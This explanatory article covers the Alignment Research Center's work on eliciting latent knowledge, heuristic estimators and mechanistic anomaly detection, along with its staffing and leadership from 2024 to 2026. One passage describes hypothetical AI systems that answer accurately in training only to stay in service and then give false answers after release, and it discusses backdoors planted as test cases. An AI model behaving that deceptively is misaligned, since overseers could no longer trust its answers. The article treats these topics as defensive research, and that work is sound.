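# The Alignment Research Center's heuristic estimator research after Paul Christiano's departure in 2024

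## The Alignment Research Center and the idea of a heuristic argument

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit that looks for a mathematical way to predict what a neural network will do by reasoning from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of running the network on examples. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021, after running the OpenAI team that worked on aligning language models, which means getting them to do what people intend. He left ARC for the US government in April 2024 and returned as executive director in August 2026.

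There was reason to doubt it, because Christiano co-wrote both documents that set ARC's research direction, and both end with open problems. The first is a 2021 report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, and the second is a 2022 paper on reasoning that falls short of proof. To judge what happened after April 2024, a reader needs to know what those problems were and how far ARC had got with them.

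Many people knew ARC in those years for its evaluations team, ARC Evals, which measured what language models could do when they acted on their own. This work was separate from ARC's theoretical research. On December 4, 2023, the team announced that it was becoming an independent non-profit and taking the name METR. The theoretical research stayed at ARC.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

ARC first worked on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means training a capable model to answer plain questions honestly whenever the answer is clear and the model's own computations already contain it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with the example of a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the security camera will show after each sequence of actions that an automated guard might take, and people favour the sequences whose predicted footage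 looks good. Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the network must in some form compute that the tampering takes place. One could therefore train an extra output, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. But either of two different reporters would do well in training. One translates the network's internal picture into human terms, while the other predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude. Their answers agree in every case that people can check, but differ when the tampering is too clever for people to spot.

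Better training data seemed the natural fix, but for each scheme to produce it, Christiano and colleagues could describe a case in which the wrong reporter would still get full marks. In one such scheme, a person would operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the true labels. AI assistants could help that person find subtler tricks. A single plausible counterexample was enough to reject a proposal, even if nobody expected real networks to behave that way. The Alignment Research Center concedes that this method may miss strategies that exploit some structure in realistic models, but values it because researchers can discard most ideas on paper. In the Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a contest that offered $5,000 to $50,000 for strategies that got past all the known counterexamples, the organisers wrote that better data would probably not be enough. They suspected that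 a solution had to depend on the model's structure as well as its answers.

That suspicion led the Alignment Research Center to turn to explanations. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a post it published in November 2022, proposes taking training cases in which the diamond really did stay put and finding out, in terms of the network's weights, why the network predicts a steady image of a diamond. The next step is to check whether the same explanation covers a new case. If a robber puts a fake in place between two frames of video, the image is also steady, but only because the robber matched the fake to the original. The old explanation, that a stable arrangement of atoms goes on reflecting light in the same way, no longer applies.

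ARC had already named this approach as its top candidate in 2021, so it was narrowing its focus more than changing its mind. But all of its work now depended on defining "explanation" exactly enough for a computer to check one, and ARC did not have such a definition.

### Reasoning that falls short of proof

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, looked for the answer in mathematicians' and physicists' habit of assuming that events are independent. Take twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Calculating how often x and x + 2 are both prime is extraordinarily hard. But multiplying the two probabilities, as for two coin tosses, gives 1/(ln N)², or about N/(ln N)² twin pairs below N. That estimate grows without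 limit as N increases, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes. Mathematicians believed this when the paper came out, though nobody had proved it.

The multiplication rests on the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds an argument that they are related. A heuristic argument supports an estimate of a mathematical quantity without proving it, and further arguments can revise the estimate. In the twin prime case, x + 2 is odd whenever x is a prime above 2, which doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime. This and the other known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30 per cent. For the pair x and x + 1, the same multiplication also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

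Christiano and colleagues stress that none of this was new; the mathematician Terence Tao had stated the principle in almost the same form in a 2012 blog post. Christiano's group wanted a version for computers, like the one that already exists for proofs. A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns "true", "false" or, if the proof does not hold, no verdict. A heuristic estimator would be a similar program, a hypothetical algorithm G that takes an expression Y and an argument π and returns a number G(Y | π), the best guess at the value of Y given π.

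Unlike a proof checker, G must always return an estimate, even if it is only a default one because π is empty. A single heuristic argument also doesn't settle a question the way a proof does. If Alice finds a reason to raise an estimate and Bob finds a reason to lower it, π has to include both reasons, and G's estimate has to account for both.

For example, suppose a small logic circuit takes random bits x, y and z, each equal to 1 half of the time. One gate computes (x AND y) and another computes (y AND z), so each gate is true a quarter of the time. Without any argument, G estimates how often both are true by presuming that the gates are independent and multiplying: 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Now suppose π includes the fact that y feeds both gates. Half of the time y is 0, and both gates are false. The other half of the time y is 1, and the gates copy x and z. Nothing in π connects x with z, so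 G presumes they are independent and estimates that both gates are true 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the time in this half. The revised estimate is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, which is exact because both gates are true only when all three bits are 1, one case in eight. G still presumes independence in the second calculation, but x and z really are independent.

Christiano and colleagues give a slightly larger circuit, also on three bits, in which the output compares two gates that share an input. Treating every gate as independent gives an estimate of 30/64, nearly a half, but the true figure is a quarter.

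A valid argument can make an estimate less accurate. Let A, B and C each be either +1 or −1, with nothing known about which, so that G estimates their sum as 0. Someone then proves that A is +1, and the estimate rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the argument has doubled the error. This example involves only bad luck, but someone who selects arguments in order to mislead can make some estimates as wrong as they like, and having two debaters argue against each other does not prevent this. An estimate from G deserves trust only if one has some idea of how the arguments in π were selected.

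Fermat's last theorem shows how sharply a heuristic estimate can be revised. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For fourth powers, the simple heuristic gives a 2.8 per cent chance that a solution exists, and small corrections lower this to 1.4 per cent and then raise it to 2.2. For cubes, the simple heuristic gives a probability of 1, although no solution exists. That estimate collapses only when one notices an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one, and then shows that every large solution arises from a smaller one in this way. It follows that if there are no solutions among small numbers, there are none at all. A heuristic argument that gives a probability of 1 therefore accounts for chance, but not for a relation that everyone has overlooked.

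The 2022 paper listed six properties that a good estimator should have, but the researchers knew of no estimator that had them all. Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, carries averages and correlations forward through a circuit step by step, but it sometimes returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

### The rival method

An easy way to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 is to run it on random inputs and average the results. This is called Monte Carlo sampling, or sampling for short. Mean squared error, the average of the squared difference between an estimate and the truth, is a convenient measure for comparing sampling with reasoning. For the two gates, sampling with n random inputs has a mean squared error of (1/8 × 7/8)/n. The naive estimate of 1/16 is off by 1/16, so its squared error is 1/256. Sampling therefore needs 28 random inputs to do as well as the naive estimate. The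 corrected argument has no error, while sampling has some error however many inputs it uses. With three bits, the comparison has little practical importance because anyone can check all eight inputs. But each additional bit doubles the number of inputs, so checking them all soon becomes infeasible.

A neural network resembles a very large circuit that works on numbers instead of bits. One of the simplest kinds is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which alternates matrix multiplications with a fixed non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. To estimate an MLP's average output on random inputs, one can again either run it many times or reason forward through its layers.

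Christiano and colleagues wrote that seeing a circuit output 1 on a thousand random inputs is more convincing than a heuristic argument to the same effect, because no overlooked relation can overturn it. Their objection was that sampling does not show why the circuit outputs 1. One could sample a cryptographically scrambled circuit and get the same figure without understanding anything about it. They preferred deduction from the circuit's definition, and illustrated the difference with a sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms. Suppose one computes a thousand of the terms at random and each is 7. From sampling, one would conclude that the rest also average about 7. A deductive estimator would correct its figures for only those thousand terms, because nothing in the sum's definition connects one term to another.

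The distinction between deduction and sampling is intuitive, but the researchers could not define it. Banning randomness would not rule out sampling, since a fixed list of random-looking inputs would give the same results and just as little insight. Under the paper's definition, an algorithm that only samples counts as a heuristic estimator. This gap matters because the programme's goal is to find explanations, and much of the case for deduction rests on what it would make possible.

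### Two intended uses

One use of heuristic arguments is low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model produces an output too rare to appear in samples. Telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by sampling takes about 2²⁵⁶ runs, more than any computer will ever complete, but a heuristic argument can estimate such probabilities. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, and a heuristic argument can estimate the chance that at least one 256-bit input gives an output of all zeros. Treating the output bits as independent gives each input a chance of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Also treating the 2²⁵⁶ inputs as independent of one another gives a chance of about 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, that at least one succeeds. Christiano and colleagues were concerned about rare catastrophic failures, which a model might never show in testing and might still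 produce in use.

The other use, mechanistic anomaly detection, generalises the question about the vault. It means flagging an output that looks good but came from a different mechanism than usual. Unlike the familiar kind of anomaly detection, which searches for odd inputs, it applies even when the input may look ordinary. Filan (2023), introducing a podcast interview with Mark Xu, described the purpose of the 2022 paper as formalising heuristic reasoning so that a mechanistic anomaly might be defined mathematically.

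The Alignment Research Center's proposed procedure starts with an explanation made of many parts, each of which accounts for some share of the training cases in which the diamond appears safe. If the training data has been prepared carefully enough to ensure that tampering accounts for at most a small fraction ε of those cases, any selection of parts that covers at least 1 − ε of the behaviour might be the full set of innocent reasons. Given a new input, one checks whether every such selection explains the network's prediction, and assumes tampering if any of them does not.

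This caution can cause false alarms. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, a clever defence that stops a robber is a new reason for the diamond to appear safe, so the detector would raise the alarm even though the defence had worked. ARC's tentative remedy was to add another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defence works, the camera and plate agree because the diamond is in place, whereas a robber who fakes both readings makes them agree without the diamond. ARC set aside the question of how to put this into practice, which depended on what form explanations would take.

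ARC also hoped to catch a more worrying kind of system that gives accurate answers in training only because accuracy keeps it in service, then gives false ones after release. For experiments, it recommended backdoors, which are hidden triggers deliberately trained into a network, because researchers can then be certain that two mechanisms exist. Other groups ran experiments on anomaly detection, with mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, 2025) found no detector that worked across all models and tasks, though it did not test heuristic arguments.

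Neither use requires a person to understand the explanation. This is the main difference from interpretability, which tries to make the workings of networks understandable to people. An argument π for a large model could be as long as the model itself, provided that G can process it. Formal proofs don't need a human reader either, but unlike heuristic arguments they require certainty, and Christiano and colleagues doubted that one could prove even simple facts about small networks.

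*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* sets out the Alignment Research Center's plan to define explanations formally, find them for the behaviours that matter, and check whether a new instance of a behaviour falls under the explanation found. ARC expected significant progress on the definition and the checking within six months. It had "no simple intuitive story" of why the search for explanations should succeed, and it regarded this as the main technical risk. It still planned to give the search closer to 30 than 70 per cent of its research effort, because it is hard to look for explanations before settling what counts as one. Once ARC had a definition, finding explanations would become a well-posed search problem that computers could attack by trial and improvement. If the search proved hopeless, ARC expected interpretability researchers to run into much the same obstacle.

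## Leadership, staff and money from 2024 to 2026

The group looking for these explanations was very small. *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, a notice from before Christiano's departure, lists three permanent members of ARC's theory team: Mark Xu, Jacob Hilton and Christiano, who led it. Up to three temporary researchers worked alongside them. Each person usually worked on a problem alone and checked in often with a research adviser. When Christiano left, ARC lost the person who had done most to set its direction and, on those numbers, a third of its permanent researchers.

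### Hilton's leadership

Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced AI models. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, where he was technical lead. The OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in 2026, says that in government he evaluated leading models, including for abilities relevant to national security, and worked on ways to reduce the risks. This practical testing was very different from research on heuristic arguments. He also left the trust that oversees the AI company Anthropic when he entered government, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026).

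Hilton ran ARC in Christiano's absence as president and executive director. He has a PhD in set theory from the University of Leeds. According to *Jacob Hilton*, a profile by MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety research, he previously worked at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, on how performance grows with a model's size, and on interpretability. He had already worked on ARC's agenda under Christiano, so ARC did not have to find an outsider and teach it to them.

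Xu, who co-wrote the 2021 report and the 2022 paper, left the staff and became a collaborator. Hilton was then the only one of the three permanent members still on staff.

David Matolcsi, another researcher, left ARC and later worked for the European AI Office. In *Low Probability Estimation*, part of a series of posts on ARC's research, Matolcsi describes the ARC job as work on "Paul Christiano's theoretical alignment agenda". ARC announced the series, which examines several obstacles it faces, on its own blog. Hilton credited Matolcsi again in early 2026, in a post about joint work with visitors and collaborators, so Matolcsi contributed to ARC's research even after leaving its staff.

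### A shrinking and growing team

ARC had five full-time researchers in both August 2025 and January 2026, and it seems to have had six by May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) lists five people besides Christiano with ARC addresses: Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte, Michael Winer, George Robinson and Hilton. Eric Neyman, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on heuristic arguments, would be the sixth. He was not an author of the 2026 paper, but he still gave ARC as his employer on his profile at the web forum LessWrong.

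None of the May paper's four joint first authors was on the old list of permanent staff. Only its two senior authors, Hilton and Christiano, had been permanent members before Christiano left. So by 2026 newcomers were doing much of the technical work, though the method they were developing had started with Christiano, the founder.

On September 20, 2026, the Alignment Research Center again listed five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Wu and Winer. Neyman and Robinson were no longer among them. Excluding Christiano, the number of researchers fell from six to four during the months in which he returned. ARC counts him as full-time, although by then he also had a part-time government job and a seat on OpenAI's non-profit board.

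One other person, Harshita Khera, handled operations. ARC's board consisted of Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin, with Christiano as president. Christiano, the founder, was back in charge of both the research and the organisation.

### Hiring and money

In the hiring round before Christiano's departure, ARC looked for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science, and did not require previous AI alignment research. It paused hiring in January 2024, three months before he left, and said it expected to resume later.

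Several of ARC's researchers first came as interns or visitors. Neyman was an intern there in 2022. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a two-week visit to ARC's office in Berkeley, California, at the invitation of Winer, who was a physics postdoc when he made the offer in December 2025. Five months later Winer was a joint first author of ARC's paper, with an ARC address. ARC also looked for mathematically trained fellows through MATS. Internships, visits and fellowships are a sensible way to recruit for a subject few people already know, because both sides can find out whether someone has anything to contribute. But they make the staff list a poor measure of how many people worked on the research.

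In August 2026, in *Returning to ARC*, Christiano advertised for a chief of staff and an automation lead rather than conventional researchers. The chief of staff would take over hiring, funding, communication and nearly everything else except the direction of research. The automation lead would build tools that let AI systems do more of ARC's technical work, and would secure access to models and computing power. Christiano wanted ARC to automate itself as quickly as possible. He planned another hiring round for researchers within a few months and expected the organisation to grow rapidly.

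Three new names, James Brownlie, Yuqi Pan and Neekon Vafa, are among the nine authors listed on Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues' *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (2026), a note that ARC published on December 4. Vafa, a theoretical computer scientist, has a fellowship from 2026 to 2029 according to Harvard Society of Fellows' *Neekon Vafa*, and was more likely a visitor than an employee. Brownlie and Pan could have been either. Neyman is also listed as an author, more than two months after ARC's staff list stopped including him.

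The project behind that note took about six months and roughly one person-year of work by staff and visitors, a large commitment for a group with five full-time researchers. An OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture closely related to the project's main one, which is now very likely false. Hilton and colleagues called the project a strategic mistake, even given what they knew when they began it, because they should have expected AI systems to become able to solve such a precisely stated problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure. Christiano's plan to hire an automation lead fit this shift, but ARC had probably already used much of that person-year by August.

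ARC's sources of funding are much less clear. It asks for donations on its website, and *Alignment Research Center*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 2022 entry for ARC in the grants database of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. These facts don't show how much income ARC had after April 2024, or whether the team stayed small for lack of money or suitable people.

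In the summer of 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* carried an advertisement for an automation lead in Berkeley, with a salary of $200,000 to $600,000 and a deadline of September 1. The duties included building AI tools for difficult mathematical research and testing new models, which closely matches the job Christiano described. If the advertisement was ARC's, the organisation could afford at least one expensive hire.

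### Who wrote the research

The author lists on ARC's publications give some idea of who did the work while Christiano was in government, but papers often appear long after the research, and people who gave advice may not be listed.

Christiano left in April 2024 but is an author of two papers that ARC released that September and October, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* and *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. Both came out within about six months of his departure, so they probably reflect earlier work. Gabriel Wu and Hilton wrote a third paper without him, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, and Hilton alone wrote an overview of how these projects were related. In February 2025 Neyman published a post on the no-coincidence principle, the claim that a regularity too unlikely to be chance always has an explanation.

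ARC then changed direction in November 2025, when its *Competing with sampling* set the goal of outperforming random sampling at predicting what neural networks do. Neyman, Hilton, Winer and Wilson Wu were among its authors, but Christiano was not. It opens with Neyman's judgement that ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster in 2025 than at any time since his internship in 2022. As a member of the team, Neyman is not a neutral judge, but he had seen ARC both under Christiano and after Christiano left, and his comparison favours the later period.

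The main publications between Christiano's departure and December 2026 are as follows.

| Date | Publication | Authors include | Christiano an author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* | Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Xu | Yes |
| October 2024 | *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* | Christiano, Hilton, Andrea Lincoln, Neyman, Xu | Yes |
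| October 2024 | *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* | Gabriel Wu, Hilton | No |
| October 2024 | Overview of ARC's research | Hilton | No |
| February 2025 | Post on the no-coincidence principle | Neyman | No |
| November 2025 | *Competing with sampling* | Neyman, Hilton, Winer, Wilson Wu | No |
| Early 2026 | Post on work with visitors and collaborators | Hilton | No |
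| May 2026 | Paper on random networks by Wu and colleagues | Wilson Wu, Lecomte, Winer, Robinson, Hilton, Christiano | Yes |
| December 2026 | Note on squared error by Hilton and colleagues | Hilton, Brownlie, Christiano, Lecomte, Neyman, Pan, Vafa, Winer, Wilson Wu | Yes |

Christiano probably resumed research with ARC between November 2025 and May 2026. Hilton (2026) described the paper on random networks as joint work with him in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* on May 7. The paper lists Christiano as joint senior author, usually the position of someone who guided the project, and gives an ARC address for him. A paper with long proofs and many experiments takes months to produce, so he may well have been involved by the start of 2026.

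However, part of the credit could be for older ideas, since the paper develops cumulant propagation, which Christiano had helped describe in 2022. The December note is better evidence of recent involvement, because he is one of its authors and the work behind it started around the middle of 2026.

Christiano's name therefore appeared on ARC's research again before the public announcement that he was coming back to lead the organization. ARC's new goal of November 2025 came before both, so it is hard to credit the change of direction to his return.

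### The return

By July 22, 2026, Christiano's website described him as ARC's executive director. He explained his return in *Returning to ARC*, which was online by August 4. Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano planned to make ARC's research his main focus for the next six months, while working one day a week at CAISI as a special government employee and spending some time advising AI developers. He said he might increase his advisory work again later.

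Christiano's case for going back starts with his guess that there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing ways of aligning and controlling AI stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Researchers try to shape what models learn from training, prevent harmful actions, and detect models with the wrong aims. He argues that these efforts could fail together. Capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers set up the details, while people become unable to recognise harmful behaviour even when someone points it out.

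In that case, existing research would mainly provide time for another approach, and Christiano expects that time to be months or years, not decades. He pictures a chaotic period in which immediate threats take up most of people's attention and AI systems are still unreliable at conceptual research. That would be a bad time to start on a hard theoretical problem, so he wants to do as much of the thinking as possible beforehand. He considers ARC the most promising single backup plan, though he gives it only about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals.

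One reader objected in the comments that existing methods already fail, since today's models do not reliably do what people intend. Christiano replied that by a breakdown he meant only that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He thinks the methods are still some way from failing by that standard, and that developers could push them much harder than they do. He accepted that this is one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. If the most likely disaster comes from poor use of methods that could have worked, a capable researcher might do more good by improving how companies use them. Christiano's choice makes sense only if preparing for the less likely case, in which the methods themselves break down, is worth taking people away from that work.

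### The OpenAI board seat

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining its board. The Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI's business and owns a significant share of it. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across all of OpenAI. According to the Foundation's announcement, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported less precisely that he was joining both boards.

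The appointment conflicts most obviously with his government job, because CAISI tests the models of companies such as OpenAI. The Foundation said in its announcement that, as a government adviser, Christiano will stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all evaluations of models, including those of its competitors. That should prevent him from favouring OpenAI directly, but it also keeps him away from the work he used to lead. Financial News reported a wider suspicion that AI companies recruit officials and academics to influence regulation, which his recusal does not address.

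The Foundation's undertaking concerns Christiano's role in government, but ARC also has its own dealings with OpenAI. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the counterexample in the December note, through what Hilton and colleagues called a "direct collaboration" between the two organisations. Christiano therefore helps oversee safety at a company that has used such a model to help his non-profit. ARC needs access to strong models if it is to automate its research, and a sceptic could fear that this need gives him a reason to be lenient with OpenAI.

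There is no sign that he has been. The collaboration may have begun before he joined the board, and ARC disclosed it, naming the two OpenAI employees who had helped. ARC also checked the counterexample in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, so accepting the mathematical result does not require trusting OpenAI.

The conflict is smaller because ARC no longer evaluates companies' models. METR does that work, and in August 2026 it published the first independent findings on OpenAI's hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Financial News. Christiano used to advise METR and sit on its board, but METR's page *Paul Christiano* now describes him as no longer affiliated.

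On the day of his appointment, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and joined because he believed OpenAI could lower it considerably. He also asked outsiders to judge every AI developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

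He has kept criticising the industry since then. In November 2026 he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at about 10 per cent and said of AI companies' work on better algorithms that "they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview he gave as a private citizen, he told Patel (2026) that the companies should pause this work until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. These demands apply to OpenAI as much as to its competitors, but they are an easier test of his independence than publicly disagreeing with one of OpenAI's own decisions would be.

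## Rules that a heuristic estimator should obey

While Christiano was still at ARC, he and his colleagues looked for a good estimator by first writing down rules that it would have to obey. Exact rules let researchers ask a mathematical question, whether any fast algorithm obeys them all, instead of only asking what a reasonable estimator would do in some situation. ARC thinks two of the properties that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2022 have held up. One is linearity, which requires the estimate of X + Y to equal the estimate of X plus the estimate of Y. The other is respect for proofs, which means that if the estimator is given a proof that Y is at least 0, its estimate of Y cannot be negative.

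These two rules are too weak to single out a sensible estimator. For logic circuits, an algorithm can satisfy both by listing the constraints the rules impose and solving for numbers that fit. But its estimates change when it receives an argument that contains no useful information. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for a further rule. The paper came out in October 2024, but most of the work dates from 2023.

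### Errors that nobody could have predicted

The new rule starts from the informal principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The same principle applies to a person who reasons well with probabilities. If they expect new evidence to raise their estimate, they should raise it now.

Suppose Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anyone calculates a root, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so G should estimate Y as 20 × 4.5 = 90. Calculating √101 gives a digit of 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. The first guess was 12 too high, but nothing known at the start suggested that it would be too high rather than too low.

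Christiano and colleagues wrote the principle as a property called iterated estimation:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

Here Π is a set of arguments about the expression Y, and Π′ is a set that contains only some of them, or none. The inner part, G(Y | Π), is G's estimate of Y given every argument in Π. The outer G estimates this value using only the arguments in Π′. The rule requires the result to equal G's estimate of Y given Π′.

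In the example of two logic gates that share an input, Y is how often both gates are true, Π′ is empty, and Π contains the fact that they share an input. The estimate is 1/16 without that fact and 1/8 with it. Iterated estimation requires G's advance estimate of the later figure to be 1/16, even though that figure will be 1/8. This is reasonable because the second gate could have used the opposite of y, in which case the gates could never both be true and the estimate would have fallen to 0. If the two discoveries are equally likely, the later estimate is on average 1/16, halfway between 0 and 1/8.

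This is odd, because the expression G(Y | Π) spells out the arguments in Π, so the outer G could process them and return 1/8. Christiano and colleagues want G to use only the arguments supplied to it as arguments, not those that appear inside the expression it is estimating. ARC's intended applications depend on this restriction. In mechanistic anomaly detection, G has to estimate how well a network will do on a new input using only Π, the explanation of the network's good results in training. A result much better than the estimate is flagged as an anomaly. An estimator that used extra information, for instance by running the network on the new input, would always get the result right, so no anomaly would ever be flagged.

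The 2024 paper also describes safe distillation, an application that needs the same restraint. Suppose people trust a slow model but want to use a fast one that behaves the same way in training. Π is an explanation of why the two agree. On an unfamiliar input, G estimates the slow model's answer from Π and a record of the fast model's internal calculations. If the reason for their agreement no longer applies, this estimate can differ from the fast model's answer, which is a sign that people shouldn't rely on that answer.

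A second property, error orthogonality, covers errors that G could predict from its estimate of something else:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

The first bracket is the error left in the estimate of Y after G has used all of Π. X is any other expression, and Π₁ and Π₂ are any two selections of arguments from Π. The outer G, which uses only Π₂, estimates the product of the error and the estimate of X. If the result is not zero, the error and the estimate of X tend to move together or in opposite directions, and adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

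For the sum of digits, let X be the sixth digit of √101. Suppose an estimator receives the calculation of this digit but still returns 90 for the sum. The larger the digit, the further 90 falls short on average. Before the digit is known, the expected product of the error and the digit is 8.25, the variance of a random digit. The estimator breaks the rule because it ignores information it was given.

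Both properties are attractive, but neither helps much in finding G. An algorithm could obey iterated estimation simply by recognising any question about its own later estimate and returning its current one. For the two gates, it would return 1/16 again without reasoning about anything. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether this trick would still work for an estimator that also had to respect proofs.

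The other difficulty is that every equation derived from the properties contains G's own code, which nobody has written yet, so the properties don't determine any estimates in simple cases. For example, an estimator that began with 1/3 for the two gates would satisfy iterated estimation as well as one that began with 1/16, provided it also gave 1/3 as its estimate of its later estimate.

### Accuracy over a distribution

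To avoid an estimator that estimates itself, Christiano and colleagues replaced the outer G with an ordinary average. They choose a probability distribution D over expressions similar to Y and require the errors to average out across it. In its simplest form, this property, which they call accuracy, means that the average error over D is zero. The general form brings in a predictor X, which is any quantity that might help to estimate Y. An estimator f is X-accurate if

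E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0

where E is the average over expressions Y from D. Setting X to 1 gives back the simplest form. If X is f itself, the condition is called self-accuracy, and it means that multiplying all the estimates by some constant would not improve them.

For example, let Y be 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3b leaves out a, but its average error is zero because a averages 0. It is also self-accurate. However, it is not a-accurate, since its error is 2a and the average of 2a × a is 2. Adding 2a to the estimator makes it exact. Accuracy for a rich collection of predictors therefore requires an estimator not only to be consistent, but also to make full use of each predictor and combine them sensibly.

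Linear regression, a statistical method for finding the best weighted sum of several predictors, always meets this standard. It seemed to offer a way to construct G by turning each argument into an estimate and using regression to set the weights. Christiano and colleagues tried this on two problems.

The first problem is to find the average product of n random quantities that follow a joint bell curve centred on 0. Products are the main difficulty in estimating the average output of a circuit that adds and multiplies, because the average of a sum is just the sum of the averages. The solution uses covariances, which measure how each pair of quantities varies together. For each way of dividing the quantities into pairs, one multiplies the covariances of those pairs, then adds up the results. Four quantities can be paired in three ways, so if C₁₂ is the covariance of the first two, the answer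 is C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃. With twenty quantities, the sum has more than 650 million terms.

An argument in this setting is a partial sum, which covers only some of the pairings. A short calculation can cover many pairings. For example, with twenty quantities in five groups of four, multiplying five three-term sums covers 243. If the covariances are themselves independent random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, each partial sum is accurate on its own.

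Combining two partial sums is much harder. Suppose each covers 100 pairings. If they share none, they should be added, each with a weight of 1. If they share all 100, each should have a weight of 1/2, to avoid counting everything twice. If they share 50, each should have a weight of 2/3. Regression therefore requires the size of the overlap, and Christiano and colleagues proved that calculating it is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Their proof turns a logical formula into two partial sums. The first has one pairing for each way of making the formula's variables true or false, and the second contains only pairings that satisfy every clause. The number of pairings in both is the number of ways to make the formula true.

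The theorem rules out a fast way of finding exact weights, unless many other counting problems thought to be hard can also be solved quickly. It does not rule out a more sophisticated combination than a weighted sum, though Christiano and colleagues conjecture that none would work.

They also tried approximating the weights by picking pairings at random from one partial sum and checking how many also belong to the other. This works well unless the partial sums are nearly the same. If two enormous sums differ by a single pairing, a random pick will almost never find it, and the number of picks required grows exponentially. A different form of regression would avoid the problem, but Christiano and colleagues believe its estimates would no longer be self-accurate.

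### When accuracy rejects a sensible estimate

Their second problem is a stronger objection to using accuracy as a rule, and it involves no such computational obstacle. The permanent of a square grid of numbers is the sum of all the products formed by taking one entry from each row and each column. If the top row is 1, 2 and the bottom row is 3, 4, the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. There is no known fast way to compute the permanent of a large grid, but presuming independence gives several simple estimates.

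For this small grid, multiplying the averages of the two rows, 1.5 and 3.5, and doubling the result because there are two products to add gives 10.5. This accounts for the rule that entries come from different rows but leaves out the rule about columns. Doing the same with the column averages, 2 and 3, gives 12. The crudest estimate leaves out both rules and uses the average of the whole grid, 2.5, which gives 2 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 12.5.

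Regression can combine the three estimates accurately over random grids whose entries follow a bell curve. The result is a multiple of the row and column estimates minus a multiple of the crude one. For a three-by-three grid with a single 1 and eight 0s, the row and column estimates are both 0 and the crude one is slightly positive. The combined estimate is therefore negative, even though a grid without negative numbers can't have a negative permanent.

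A single bad estimate is not a serious problem, because heuristic arguments can be corrected. It should be possible to add the argument that no entry is negative and get an estimate that is consistent with it and still accurate. The only candidate Christiano and colleagues could suggest was a special case that returns the same constant for every grid without negative entries, which would discard everything the other three arguments had contributed.

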